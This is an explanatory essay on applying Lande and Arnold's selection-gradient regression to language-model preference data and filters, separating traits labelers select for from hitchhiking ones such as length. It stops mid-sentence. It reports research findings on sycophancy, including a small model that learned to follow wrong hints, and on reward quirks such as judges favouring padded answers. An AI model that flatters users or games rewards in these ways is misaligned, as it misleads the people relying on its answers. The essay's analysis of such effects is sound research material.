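# Direct selection and hitchhiking traits in preference data and filtered synthetic data

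## Preference data, filters and traits that rise without being rewarded

When people or programs choose among a language model's answers, the answers they keep differ from the ones they drop in many ways. The kept answers may be more accurate, longer, more confident and more heavily formatted. Some of these differences influenced the choice, while others were only correlated with the ones that did. A model trained on the kept answers learns from all of these differences. Biologists face the same problem when they ask which features of an animal helped it survive. They have developed terms for it and a regression method, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983.

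### Pairs, reward models and filters

A language model is in effect a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which developers call the policy during training. The same prompt can produce a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next. Developers use this variation by collecting several answers, having a person or an automated system choose among them, and training the policy to make answers like the chosen ones more likely.

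Preference data usually records a choice as a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to collect these pairs. Paid labelers compare two answers on a scale, sometimes with a midpoint for ties, and developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss. Chat applications show users two answers and ask which is better. AI models also do some of the labeling. For mathematics problems, a program can check the answers and pair a correct one with an incorrect one, without anyone expressing a preference. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in its pair, and both may be wrong.

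Developers can train the policy directly on the pairs, but they often first train a reward model, which scores single responses. The most common kind, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a Bradley-Terry reward model, gives each response a score r and predicts that a labeler will prefer A to B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance. The reward model can then score millions of responses in place of the labelers.

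A filter is any rule, reward model or judge that keeps some generated texts for training and discards the rest. In rejection sampling, for example, the policy writes several candidates for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains on the candidates kept. Keeping only the top scorer out of n is called best-of-n. The textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. Filters matter more now that models write so much of their own training text. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, dates this change to GPT-4-class models, because earlier models were too unreliable to write training text.

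A preference pair keeps the loser on record and a filter throws it away, so the two look like different kinds of data. Mathematically they are close relatives. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains only on the picks. With K = 2 the pick follows the Bradley-Terry formula for a preference pair. As K grows, one round of retraining multiplies the probability of each response x by

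exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over all the model's responses).

This factor averages 1. A response with a factor of 2 becomes twice as common, and one with a factor of 0.5 becomes half as common. Biologists call the same quantity relative fitness. After t rounds, the loop reaches the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for diverging from the starting model. The proof assumes a model that can fit any distribution exactly, so real training will follow it only roughly. This selection can happen without anyone intending it. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of the image generator Midjourney, whose users see four pictures and enlarge the one they like. The enlarged pictures then go into a public dataset.

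In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen define selection, in the scientific sense, as a change in the distribution of traits in a population, and they allow that in social settings it may involve deliberate choice. Here the population is the set of candidate responses, and the change is the difference in traits between that set and the responses that win or survive.

### Why are the chosen answers longer?

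Preferred answers are often longer than rejected ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but did no better on safety. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. A survey had first asked these people how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but not about length. Yet among responses to the same prompt, features such as length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the surveyed qualities. The difference in length is not always large, however. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

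Labelers may prefer longer responses because they like length itself or because they like detail, which takes more words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length from reward scores, but acknowledges that some correlation between length and preference may be legitimate, since people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis of AI judges which found that longer responses won mainly because they contained more information.

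A trait may also fall between direct selection and hitchhiking. Chen and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that readers cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and must infer it from cues. A labeler who wants an informative answer may take length as a sign of one. Length then influences the choice, even though the labeler would deny caring about it. Labelers' stated reasons are limited evidence of whether this happened, because in the same study the reasons people gave matched the qualities they perceived more closely than the measurable features of the text.

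### Direct and indirect selection

A trait is any property of a response that someone can score, such as its length, its agreement with the user or its expressed confidence (how certain it sounds, whether or not it is correct). Selection on a trait is direct when the trait itself changes a response's chance of being kept. It is indirect when the trait's average changes because selection acts on something correlated with it.

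Suppose five of ten candidate answers include a worked example. Of those five, four are 300 words long and one is 100, while of the other five, one is 300 words long and four are 100. The average across all ten is 200 words. A filter that keeps only the answers with an example, and keeps all of them, raises the average to 260, even though it doesn't measure length and keeps the 100-word answer along with the four longer ones. Length is a hitchhiking trait here because its average shifts under selection although nothing selected for it.

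Conversely, a trait can be under direct selection while its average stays the same. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a laboratory study of the water boatman, an aquatic insect whose males compete for females. In direct contests between males, a large body was an advantage and a large pala, a clawlike segment on the foreleg, was a disadvantage. But big males also tended to have big palae, so the two effects offset each other and the experiment showed no net selection on pala size. Similarly, labelers could mark answers down for wordiness while the chosen answers are no shorter than the rejected ones, because labelers also favor detail, which adds length. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers would not reveal the penalty for wordiness.

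The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the distinction its standard wording. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he writes that there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the individuals that have it show higher average fitness, whatever the cause. His 1984 essay *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* illustrates this with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the cylinder is shaken, each ball falls as far as its size allows. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so the black balls end up at the bottom. There was selection of black balls but selection for smallness, and a hitchhiking trait corresponds to the colour.

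Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, doubted that a theory of natural selection could be used to identify which of two such traits selection is for. Sober replied that "selection for" is a causal notion and that causal facts settle the matter, in nature as in the toy. That seems right, but it means the question needs causal evidence. Counting balls can't answer it, since every small ball in the cylinder is black. One has to look at the holes, or drop in a small pink ball and see where it lands.

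When nearly every longer answer in preference data is also more detailed, it is hard to tell which trait labelers are selecting for. Agreement among labelers does not resolve this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys compare legal documents written by a model. They warn that raters can agree closely while converging on surface cues only loosely tied to quality. Labelers' criteria can't be inspected directly, so the remaining test is to vary length without varying detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried something similar on AI judges, comparing answers with versions that only added filler. Three judges leaned towards the padded version, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on the study's measure of that preference, while Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. All four usually picked the longer answer when it was more complete. So one judge can select for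 length itself while another selects for completeness and favours longer answers only as a result, and a claim that "length is selected for" needs to specify which labeler or judge is choosing.

### What "hitchhiking" meant in genetics

"Hitchhiking" at first had a narrower meaning, in genetics. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces the term to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer, but most people credit Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. Their model starts with a favourable mutation on a single chromosome. As the mutation spreads, nearby alleles (variants of a gene) on that chromosome spread with it, even if they do nothing for survival, because offspring tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Recombination, which swaps segments between paired chromosomes, gradually separates these alleles from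 the mutation.

The hitchhiking effect is therefore very local. Maynard Smith and Haigh consider a mutation that confers a 10% advantage and starts at a frequency of one in a million. For its spread to reduce the frequency of a competing neutral allele at a nearby gene by 90%, recombination between the two sites must occur in no more than about 0.036% of cases. *Genetic hitchhiking* (Barton, 2000) reviews later theory, which also covers looser linkage.

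In text responses, a trait can hitchhike through any statistical association with a selected trait. Length and detail may go together because human writers combine them, because the policy learned to, or because of the prompts in the dataset. This association is easier to change than a gene's position on a chromosome. If a developer asks the policy for dense, short answers, length and detail will be less strongly correlated among the candidates, and the same labelers with the same tastes may then leave length unchanged.

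### What the chooser responds to and what the developer wants

Whether a chooser responds to a trait is a causal question, separate from whether the developer wants the trait rewarded. The second question depends on the developer's aims, so no amount of preference data can answer it. The word "bias" conflates the two. Someone who finds that winning answers are longer and calls it a length bias has claimed both that length caused those answers to win and that it should not have.

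A trait is a wanted target if the chooser responds to it and the developer wants that, as with correctness when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems. If the developer would rather the chooser did not respond to the trait, it is an unwanted target and can fairly be called a bias. The filler that three AI judges favored is an unwanted target. So is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, to the extent that raters reward agreement for its own sake. Lambert lists sycophancy among the faults of preference data that reflect issues within people and often fall outside the labeling criteria.

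A trait can also rise without influencing the choice. Labelers who reward explanations will get more uses of the word "because", which is a harmless hitchhiker. Sycophancy can be a harmful one. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic. When the hints in its training prompts were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. Sycophancy can therefore be a bias in one setting and a hitchhiker in another, and the repairs differ. To correct a bias, the developer has to change how the chooser judges candidates, perhaps by giving labelers better instructions. The chooser may already be doing exactly what the developer asked when a hitchhiker rises, because the problem is which traits occur together among the candidates.

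It can also be hard to tell wanted traits from unwanted ones. The French government's public arena for comparing chatbots collects votes from ordinary users, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes the influence of answer style on those votes as difficult to separate from genuine preference. If people like a style, a developer may decide to reward it. People also differ in what they prefer. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues studied, participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight than others did.

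A case from OpenAI is hard to classify on both questions. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. This establishes selection of the word but not selection for it, since playful answers may simply mention more creatures. OpenAI describes the cause in both ways, saying in one place that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors and in another that it rewarded a playful style in which the word sometimes turned up. Its view of the trait also changed. A single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", but the habit grew over several generations of models, and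 OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

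## How regression separates direct from indirect selection

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of splitting organisms into separate traits, thinking of a way each one might have been useful, and treating that story as an explanation. Lande and Arnold (1983) took up this complaint on the first page of *The measurement of selection on correlated characters* and proposed measurement as the alternative to "the fabrication of adaptive scenarios". Someone who notices that winning answers are longer and concludes that labelers like length is telling the same kind of story.

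Field biologists were already measuring traits one at a time before 1983, as Svensson (2023) recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, but the shift in one trait combines selection on that trait with selection on everything correlated with it. The statistician Karl Pearson had described a way to separate these two effects in 1903, but few biologists knew of it. In 1979, Lande defined the selection gradient as a purely theoretical quantity. Arnold recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Lande and Arnold 1983*, that he wrote out the gradient's terms for two traits and noticed that they resembled a partial correlation. He told Lande the next day, and Lande quickly worked out that the gradient was a set of partial regression coefficients, which meant biologists could estimate it from field data.

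### The shift in a trait's mean

For each response in a set of candidates, z is the value of one trait, such as length in words, and W is the chance of passing the filter. The response's relative fitness w is its W divided by the average W across the candidates, so w averages 1.

The mean of the trait after selection is the average of z with each response weighted by its w, or E[wz], where E stands for the average over all candidates. The selection differential is the mean after selection minus the mean before:

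S = E[wz] − E[z]

Since E[w] = 1, multiplying E[z] by E[w] changes nothing, so

S = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z)

The last step is the definition of covariance. *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* (Rogers, 2023) gives this derivation and credits the result to George Price, who published it in 1970. The result is the selection term of the Price equation in biology, whose other term covers changes that occur as traits pass to the next generation. It doesn't require the trait to follow a bell curve or fitness to rise in a straight line, and it applies both to a filter with a sharp cutoff and to one that only changes the probability of keeping an example.

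We can check this with the filter described earlier, which kept the five of ten answers that included a worked example. Each kept answer has w = 2 and each dropped one has w = 0. Four of the kept answers are 300 words long and one is 100, so E[wz] is 2 × 1,300 / 10 = 260. The mean length before selection was 200 words, so S is 260 − 200 = 60 words.

A second filter could ignore worked examples and pick at random four of the five 300-word answers and one of the five 100-word answers. The kept answers again average 260 words, so S is again 60. Length has the same selection differential under both filters, even though it is a target of this one and a hitchhiker under the other. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) make the same point about a genetic version of this covariance, which can't on its own be used to separate direct from indirect selection.

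A filter that selects for worked examples raises the share of answers with an example from 50% to 100%, while a filter that selects for length raises it only to 68% on average. An analyst who looks at the shifts in both length and examples, and knows how often the two occur together, can tell the filters apart.

### Putting all the traits into one regression

Regressing relative fitness w on a single trait z gives a slope of Cov(w, z) / Var(z), which is the selection differential divided by the trait's variance. Under the filter that selects for examples, the slope for length is 60 / 10,000, or 0.006 per word, so an answer 100 words longer has a relative fitness 0.6 higher on average. This slope correctly predicts which answers survive, but it describes the filter poorly because the filter doesn't use length.

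Lande and Arnold instead regress relative fitness on all the measured traits together:

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ + ε

Here α is a constant and ε is the part of fitness that the traits don't explain. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. ε is then uncorrelated with every trait in the regression, because if it were correlated with one, changing that trait's coefficient would reduce the sum further.

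Taking the covariance of both sides with trait i makes the constant and the error term drop out. The left side becomes Cov(w, zᵢ), which is Sᵢ. On the right, each coefficient multiplies the covariance between its trait and trait i:

Sᵢ = Pᵢ₁β₁ + Pᵢ₂β₂ + … + Pᵢₙβₙ

There is one equation like this for every trait. Written together they are S = Pβ, where P is the trait covariance matrix before selection, and solving them for the coefficients gives

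β = P⁻¹S

The regression has a unique solution unless one trait is an exact linear combination of the others. In that case no analysis of the data could separate them, as with the small black balls in Sober's toy.

Each row of S = Pβ splits the change in one trait's mean into the effects of selection on each trait. The term Pᵢᵢβᵢ is the trait's own variance times its own gradient, and it measures direct selection. Every other term is the trait's covariance with another trait times that other trait's gradient, and it measures indirect selection. Indirect selection can oppose direct selection. In an exercise from Walsh's *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (2016), two traits each have a variance of 10 and a covariance of −5, and both means rise by 5. Both gradients are therefore 1. Direct selection alone would have raised each mean by 10, but selection on the other trait lowered it by 5.

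With only two traits, measured in standard deviations and correlated at r, the gradient for trait 1 simplifies to

β₁ = (S₁ − rS₂) / (1 − r²)

In the ten answers, length and worked examples have a correlation of 0.6. The standard deviation of length is 100 words, so its shift of 60 words is 0.6 standard deviations under either filter. When the filter selects for worked examples, they shift by 1.0 standard deviation, and the gradient for length is (0.6 − 0.6 × 1.0) / 0.64 = 0. When the filter selects for length, worked examples shift by only 0.36 standard deviations, and the gradient for length is (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.6. The differential for length is the same under both filters, but the gradient is nonzero only under the filter that selects for length.

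The regression separates direct from indirect selection by comparing answers that are alike in the other traits. For example, among answers with a worked example, the example-seeking filter keeps long and short ones equally often. The comparison can only account for traits someone has measured. Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing strengths of directional selection*, expect that in most studies many unmeasured traits are also under direct selection and can shift the measured ones.

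### Substance, length and confidence

Suppose an auditor scores candidate text responses on substance, length and expressed confidence, and rescales each score to have a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.6 between substance and length, 0.2 between substance and confidence, and 0.3 between length and confidence. The chooser rewards substance with a gradient of 0.30 and confidence with a gradient of 0.10, and doesn't respond to length.

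A gradient of 0.30 means that a response one standard deviation higher in substance, with the same length and confidence, has a relative fitness 0.30 higher. If the filter keeps 20% of responses on average, it would keep about 26% of responses like this one. Multiplying each gradient by the right correlation gives the shift in each trait:

| Trait | Direct selection | Through substance | Through length | Through confidence | Total shift (S) |
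|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0.30 | – | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Length | 0 | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | – | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | – | 0.16 |

Length shifts more than confidence, although the chooser rewards confidence and ignores length. An auditor who compared only the averages of kept and original responses would therefore suspect a length bias more than a confidence bias. Over a third of the shift in confidence is also indirect, coming from its correlation with substance.

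A real audit runs in the other direction. The auditor observes the shifts (0.32, 0.21, 0.16) and the correlations, and has to recover the gradients. For these correlations the inverse matrix is

P⁻¹ = (1 / 0.582) × [0.91, −0.54, −0.02; −0.54, 0.96, −0.18; −0.02, −0.18, 0.64]

with semicolons separating the rows. The middle row gives the gradient for length:

(−0.54 × 0.32 + 0.96 × 0.21 − 0.18 × 0.16) / 0.582 = (−0.1728 + 0.2016 − 0.0288) / 0.582 = 0

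Length's own shift contributes 0.2016, and the shifts in substance and confidence cancel it exactly, so the result for length is 0. The other two rows give 0.1746 / 0.582 = 0.30 for substance and 0.0582 / 0.582 = 0.10 for confidence.

The shift in length is real. A response one standard deviation longer than average is 21% more likely than average to pass this filter, because it tends to have more substance and sound more confident. The kept texts are therefore longer on average, and a model trained on them is trained on longer texts. The zero gradient means that padding a response, with its other traits unchanged, would not make it more likely to pass.

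By the same arithmetic, the shift in length would fall from 0.21 to 0.03 if substance and length were uncorrelated among the candidates, even with the same chooser. With the original correlations, adding a length penalty with a gradient of −0.21 would cancel the shift exactly.

### Bugs and sparrows after storms

Lande and Arnold tried their method on two groups of animals that had been through storms. Arnold and a friend collected one group on April 19, 1981, on the Indiana shore of Lake Michigan, where live and dead insects lay along the waterline. They took the first 94 adult pentatomid bugs (stink bugs) they found, of which 39 were alive. Lande and Arnold supposed that a storm had knocked them into the lake while the bugs were trying to migrate north across it.

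They measured the head, the thorax (the middle section of the body), the scutellum (a shield-shaped plate on the back) and the wing. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, reproduces the results. In standard deviations they are:

| Trait | Shift in mean (S) | Gradient (β) ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
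| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The gradients show strong selection for a larger thorax, which is not apparent from the shifts alone. Average wing length and scutellum size fell, but average thorax size barely changed. Thorax and wing size have a correlation of 0.71, so selection against long wings also reduced thorax size and nearly canceled the direct effect. In the thorax row of S = Pβ, direct selection contributes 0.58, while indirect selection contributes −0.53 through the wing, −0.10 through the scutellum and −0.02 through the head. These add up to −0.07, and the small difference from the published shift of −0.06 is attributable to rounding.

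The scutellum looks like a hitchhiker. Its average size fell by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which Lande and Arnold found statistically significant, but its selection gradient (−0.17 ± 0.15) is about the size of its standard error. Most of the fall came from selection on the wing. The scutellum may still have affected survival, because the estimate is compatible with moderate selection against large scutella as well as with none.

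Together, the gradients suggest that the storm selected on proportions more than on size. A bug one standard deviation above average in both wing and thorax would lose 0.74 in relative fitness because of its wings and gain 0.58 because of its thorax, for a net change of only −0.16. Bugs with long wings for their thorax were at a disadvantage. The regression doesn't explain why, and Lande and Arnold noted that their analysis can reveal the targets of selection "without identifying the selective agent(s)".

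The wing gradient is also so steep that the straight line is a fair summary only near the average bug. About 41% of the bugs survived. The regression predicts roughly 11% survival for a bug with wings one standard deviation longer than average and every other trait average. At two standard deviations, it predicts a negative chance of survival.

The other dataset, which was already famous, came from the biologist Hermon Bumpus. After a violent snowstorm in February 1898, people brought 136 house sparrows to his laboratory at Brown University, where 72 survived and 64 died. Bumpus measured them, and Why Evolution Is True's *Lost birds and natural selection* (2013) describes how he found that the dead were generally those furthest from the average in either direction. Lande and Arnold estimated gradients of −0.27 to −0.52 on traits related to size, which Svensson reads as selection for smaller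 birds. Arnold told Sridhar that they wanted another dataset because the sparrow sample wasn't huge and selection in it wasn't strong, so it did a poor job of showing what the method could do.

Later work on the same sparrows gave conflicting answers about how size affected survival. A 1996 reanalysis, *The Bumpus house sparrow data*, combined seven measurements into factors for general size, leg size and head size. Survival rose with general size, and birds with short wings survived better once the analysis accounted for size. Buttemer (1992), in *Overnight survival by house sparrows*, describes a similar conflict among the adult males. No single one of six skeletal measurements separated survivors from non-survivors, but survivors were significantly larger on a score that combined all six. Buttemer concludes that the interpretations depend directly on which measurements a researcher uses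 to infer size.

"Size" meant something different in each analysis, so these results don't show that the regression is broken. They do show that it is risky to quote a gradient without listing the other traits in the regression. An auditor of preference data would face the same problem when reporting a gradient for "quality" if one version of the quality score included completeness and another left it out.

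In Darwin's finches, outside evidence supports the gradients. During a 1977 drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, most of the medium ground finches died, and the survivors were larger on average in every trait studied. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports that the gradients indicated selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks but gave no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have risen only through its correlation with the other two traits. The birds had eaten the small seeds first, leaving large ones, and separate observations showed that finches with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds. This evidence about feeding is a much better reason to believe the gradient for beak depth than its statistical significance.

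### Choosing a scale

A gradient in raw units measures the change in relative fitness per unit of the trait, such as per word or per kilogram. Raw gradients aren't comparable between traits measured in different units, such as words of length and points of confidence. The usual solution is to multiply each gradient by the trait's standard deviation, as in the tables above. Morrissey, in *Armidale Selection Practicals*, regrets that many people now treat this step as part of the method, even though the definition of a gradient doesn't require it.

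Standardised gradients can mislead when someone compares different populations. Hereford and colleagues imagine two populations under identical selection, each with a raw gradient of 0.1, but with trait variances of 20 and 15. The standardised gradients are 0.45 and 0.39, so selection appears stronger in the more variable population. The same can happen with text. If each extra word raises relative fitness by 0.001, the standardised gradient for length is 0.1 among candidates whose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, and 0.2 where the standard deviation is 200 words. An auditor could easily report that one group of labelers cares twice as much about length as another when the groups differ only in the responses they saw.

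Hereford and colleagues prefer to multiply the raw gradient by the trait's mean, which gives the change in relative fitness for a proportional change in the trait. With a raw gradient of 0.001 per word and a mean of 200 words, the result is 0.2, so making a response 10% longer raises its relative fitness by about 0.02. The scale has a natural benchmark, because the gradient for fitness itself is always 1. But it works only for traits with a true zero, such as length. A confidence rating from 1 to 5 has no true zero, so relabelling the scale 0 to 4 would change the result. For most traits in an audit, reporting the raw gradient alongside the standard deviation and letting readers convert is probably best.

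Teaching slides from EQGW, a 2025 course in evolutionary quantitative genetics, give a median gradient, measured in standard deviations, of 0.153 for natural selection in the wild and 0.250 for sexual selection. The wing gradient in the bugs was large, nearly five times the median for natural selection.

### Curved selection and a missing factor of two

A straight line can't represent a preference for medium-length answers. If labelers reject both the curt and the rambling, the average length may not move and the gradient for length may be zero, although length matters a great deal. Bumpus had described this sort of pattern in the sparrows. Lande and Arnold handled it by adding squared terms and products of traits to the regression. For two traits, each measured from its mean, the equation becomes

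w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

The coefficients γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ measure curvature. A negative value means fitness curves downward, as it does around a preferred middle value (stabilizing selection). A positive value means fitness curves upward, which can favor both extremes (disruptive selection). The coefficient γ₁₂ measures how the effect of one trait on fitness depends on the other. If labelers reward a confident tone in substantial answers and penalize it in thin ones, γ₁₂ for substance and confidence is positive, even if confidence has no effect on average.

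A negative γ doesn't guarantee a peak within the data. Fitness may rise throughout the data and only level off, as it would if the first few hundred words of detail helped more than the next few hundred. Phillips and Arnold (1989) describe such a curve as a combination of directional and nonlinear selection, whereas under Lande and Arnold's original terms it would be partly "stabilizing". Finding out whether a dataset contains a peak requires calculating where the fitted curve peaks and checking whether any responses lie beyond that point.

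The ½ in front of the squared terms makes γ equal to the curvature, or second derivative, of the fitness surface. Ordinary regression software fits the squared term without the ½, so the coefficient it prints is half of γ, which has caused a lot of confusion. Suppose γ for length is −0.2. A response one standard deviation longer or shorter than average then loses 0.1 in relative fitness, and the software prints −0.1. To report γ, the analyst has to double the coefficient and its standard error. The coefficient on the product of two traits needs no doubling, and the p-values don't change.

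Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating nonlinear selection gradients using quadratic regression coefficients*, found 33 papers in *Evolution* from 2002 to 2007 that reported these gradients. Only one reported doubling the coefficients, so they wrote to the researchers behind the others. Of the 32 papers whose method they could establish, 25 (78%) had not doubled them.

Forgetting to double the coefficients of the squared terms can change the apparent shape of the fitness surface as well as the size of the estimates. In an example from Stinchcombe and colleagues, there is no directional selection, and the regression coefficients are −0.10 for each of two squared terms and −0.15 for the product of the two traits. After doubling, γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ are both −0.20. Their product, 0.04, exceeds the square of γ₁₂, 0.0225, so the surface is a hill with its peak at the average. Without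 doubling, 0.01 is compared with 0.0225, and the surface appears to be a saddle, on which fitness rises away from the average in some directions.

Curvature also affects what the plain gradient β means. The formula β = P⁻¹S always gives the best straight-line fit. Lande and Arnold showed that β also equals the average slope of the fitness surface across the population if the traits have a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). *Stat 8931 aster models lecture slides deck 5* proves this result and comments that real data are unlikely to meet the condition. Response lengths fit the condition poorly because they usually have a long tail of very long answers. An auditor can still report β as the best linear description of what the filter did, but it may differ from the average effect of making each answer slightly longer.

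### How precise are the gradients?

The more closely two traits go together, the less data there is to separate them. If nearly every long answer is substantial and nearly every short one is thin, the estimate depends on a handful of exceptions. Statisticians measure this with the variance inflation factor, or VIF, which for each trait is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of that trait's variance that the other traits predict. With standardised traits, the standard error of a gradient is roughly the standard deviation of ε times √(VIF / n), where n is the number of responses.

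In the example with substance, length and confidence, the VIFs are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.10, so the correlations between traits inflate the standard errors only a little. If the filter keeps half of the responses, w is always 0 or 2 and has a standard deviation of 1, and the three traits explain about 11% of its variance. With 94 responses, as many as there were bugs, the gradient for confidence would be about 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, so an auditor would be unlikely to detect it. With 1,000 responses, the standard error falls to 0.03. The standard error for length would then be 0.04, so even if the true gradient were zero, the estimate could easily be 0.05 or −0.05.

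Stronger correlations between traits make the estimates much less precise. In *A note on measuring natural selection on principal component scores*, Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018) grew mouse-ear cress, a small weed common in genetics laboratories, and counted its fruits as a measure of fitness. Plants that flowered earlier also flowered for longer (correlation −0.95). Each trait was clearly related to fitness when analysed alone, with differentials of −0.37 ± 0.05 for flowering time and 0.35 ± 0.06 for duration. In a regression that included both traits and three others, the gradients were −0.30 ± 0.19 and 0.05 ± 0.18, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The VIFs were 12.5 and 11.3, above the level of 10 that many researchers treat as a warning. Yet at least one of the two traits, or something closely tied to them, evidently affected fitness.

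Chong and colleagues propose replacing the traits with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original traits. They drop the component that varies least, run the regression on the rest, and convert the results back into gradients for the original traits. This gave −0.17 ± 0.05 for flowering time and 0.17 ± 0.06 for duration. The standard errors are smaller because the method assumes that the dropped component has no effect on fitness. With a correlation of −0.95, however, that component contains most of the information about how the two traits differ in their effects. Dropping it more or less forces the method to split the credit evenly, and Chong and colleagues attribute the similar sizes of the two gradients to the correlation. In an audit meant to separate the effects of length and substance, such an even split would be misleading.

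Lande and Arnold had used principal components too, because they had nine traits and only 49 female sparrows. Biologists often can't collect more data after an event like the storm. A developer can usually sample more responses and score them with the same filter, but the number needed grows quickly as the traits become more correlated. Two traits with a correlation of 0.95 have a VIF of about 10, so separating them as precisely as two uncorrelated traits takes about ten times as many responses.

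## Running the regression on preference pairs

Each preference pair gives an auditor the data the regression needs, which are two texts whose traits can be scored and a label showing which one won. But as of early December 2026, no published study seems to have applied Lande and Arnold's method by name to preference data. An auditor has to assemble the procedure from parts that biologists, statisticians and AI researchers published separately.

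The nearest work is the hitchhiking study by Soubki and colleagues. They compute Cov(w, z) for each training step, where w is a response's probability after the step divided by its probability before, which gives S but not β. They had written the reward themselves, so they already knew what it targeted, whereas someone auditing human labels has to work that out. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) defines a quantity similar to S for training data, the "selection-induced attribute shift". In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's "linear reliance" on a set of traits. It has the form of β = P⁻¹S, with the model's score in place of relative fitness and plain averages of products in place of covariances.

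### Choosing and scoring the traits

The auditor should list the traits before looking at the labels. A test at the usual 5% level will flag, on average, two out of 40 traits that have nothing to do with the choice, so someone who keeps adding traits until one is significant will always find one. The list should include the qualities the developer wants to reward, such as correctness and completeness, as well as the suspected biases. Without a score for detail, the regression will attribute the effect of detail to length.

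Some traits can be scored by simple counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks used for bold text. Traits that depend on meaning need a human or AI judge, who shouldn't see which response won. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, recording +1, 0 or −1 according to which response had more of each. These scores are already differences, so they fit directly into the calculation below, but they don't show whether one response is slightly or much more assertive than the other.

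A list written in advance can miss traits nobody thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for traits automatically. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using about four of 32 recurring patterns. One language model describes each pattern in words. Another reads only the description and judges which response in new pairs has more of the trait. Movva and colleagues keep a pattern only if those judgments correlate with the pattern's strength in those pairs. The search never uses the preference labels, so it can't favor traits that happen to predict the winner.

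Some traits don't exist in every response, such as citation accuracy in a response without citations. Moorad (2024), in *Measuring Selection for Quantitative Traits in Human Populations*, deals with the same problem for age at first menstruation, which men don't have. The method assigns those without the trait the average among those who have it, and adds a second trait recording who has it. An auditor could assign responses without citations the average citation accuracy and add "contains citations" to the list of traits.

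### Taking differences within pairs

Give the winner of each pair a relative fitness of 2 and the loser 0, so that the average is 1. The mean of a trait after selection is then its mean among chosen responses, and the mean before selection is its mean among all responses. The selection differential is

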